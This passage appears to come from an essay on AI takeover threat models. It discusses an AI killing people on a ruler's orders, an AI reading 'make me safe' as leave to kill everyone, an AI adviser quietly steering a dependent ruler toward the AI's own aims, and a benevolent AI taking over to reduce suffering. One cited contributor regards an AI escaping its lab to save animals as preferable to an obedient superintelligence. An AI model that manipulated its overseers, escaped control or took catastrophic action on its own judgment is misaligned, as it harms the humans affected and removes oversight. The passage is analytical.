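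An AI could also kill everyone on the orders of a ruler who wanted them dead. Greenblatt's definition of an AI takeover excludes this case because a human is still in control. According to The Sociable's summary of RAND's report, AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own but could do considerable damage if someone programmed it to and gave it enough access and authority. Some orders would fall between this case and an AI takeover. A ruler might tell his AI to make sure that nobody could ever threaten him again, meaning that it should disarm his enemies, and the AI might conclude that the surest way was to kill everyone.

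An AI can also influence a human ruler. If a ruler relied on an AI adviser for everything he knew, the adviser might lead him to give orders that served the AI's aims, while he still appeared to be in charge.

An AI with good intentions might also reach a terrible conclusion. One contributor thought an AI that had learned to dislike suffering might favour taking over and then reducing or ending the human population. This is R. N. Smart's benevolent world-exploder with an AI in place of the ruler. Another thought an AI that escaped its laboratory to save animals would still be better for humanity than a typical power-hungry person with a perfectly obedient superintelligence.
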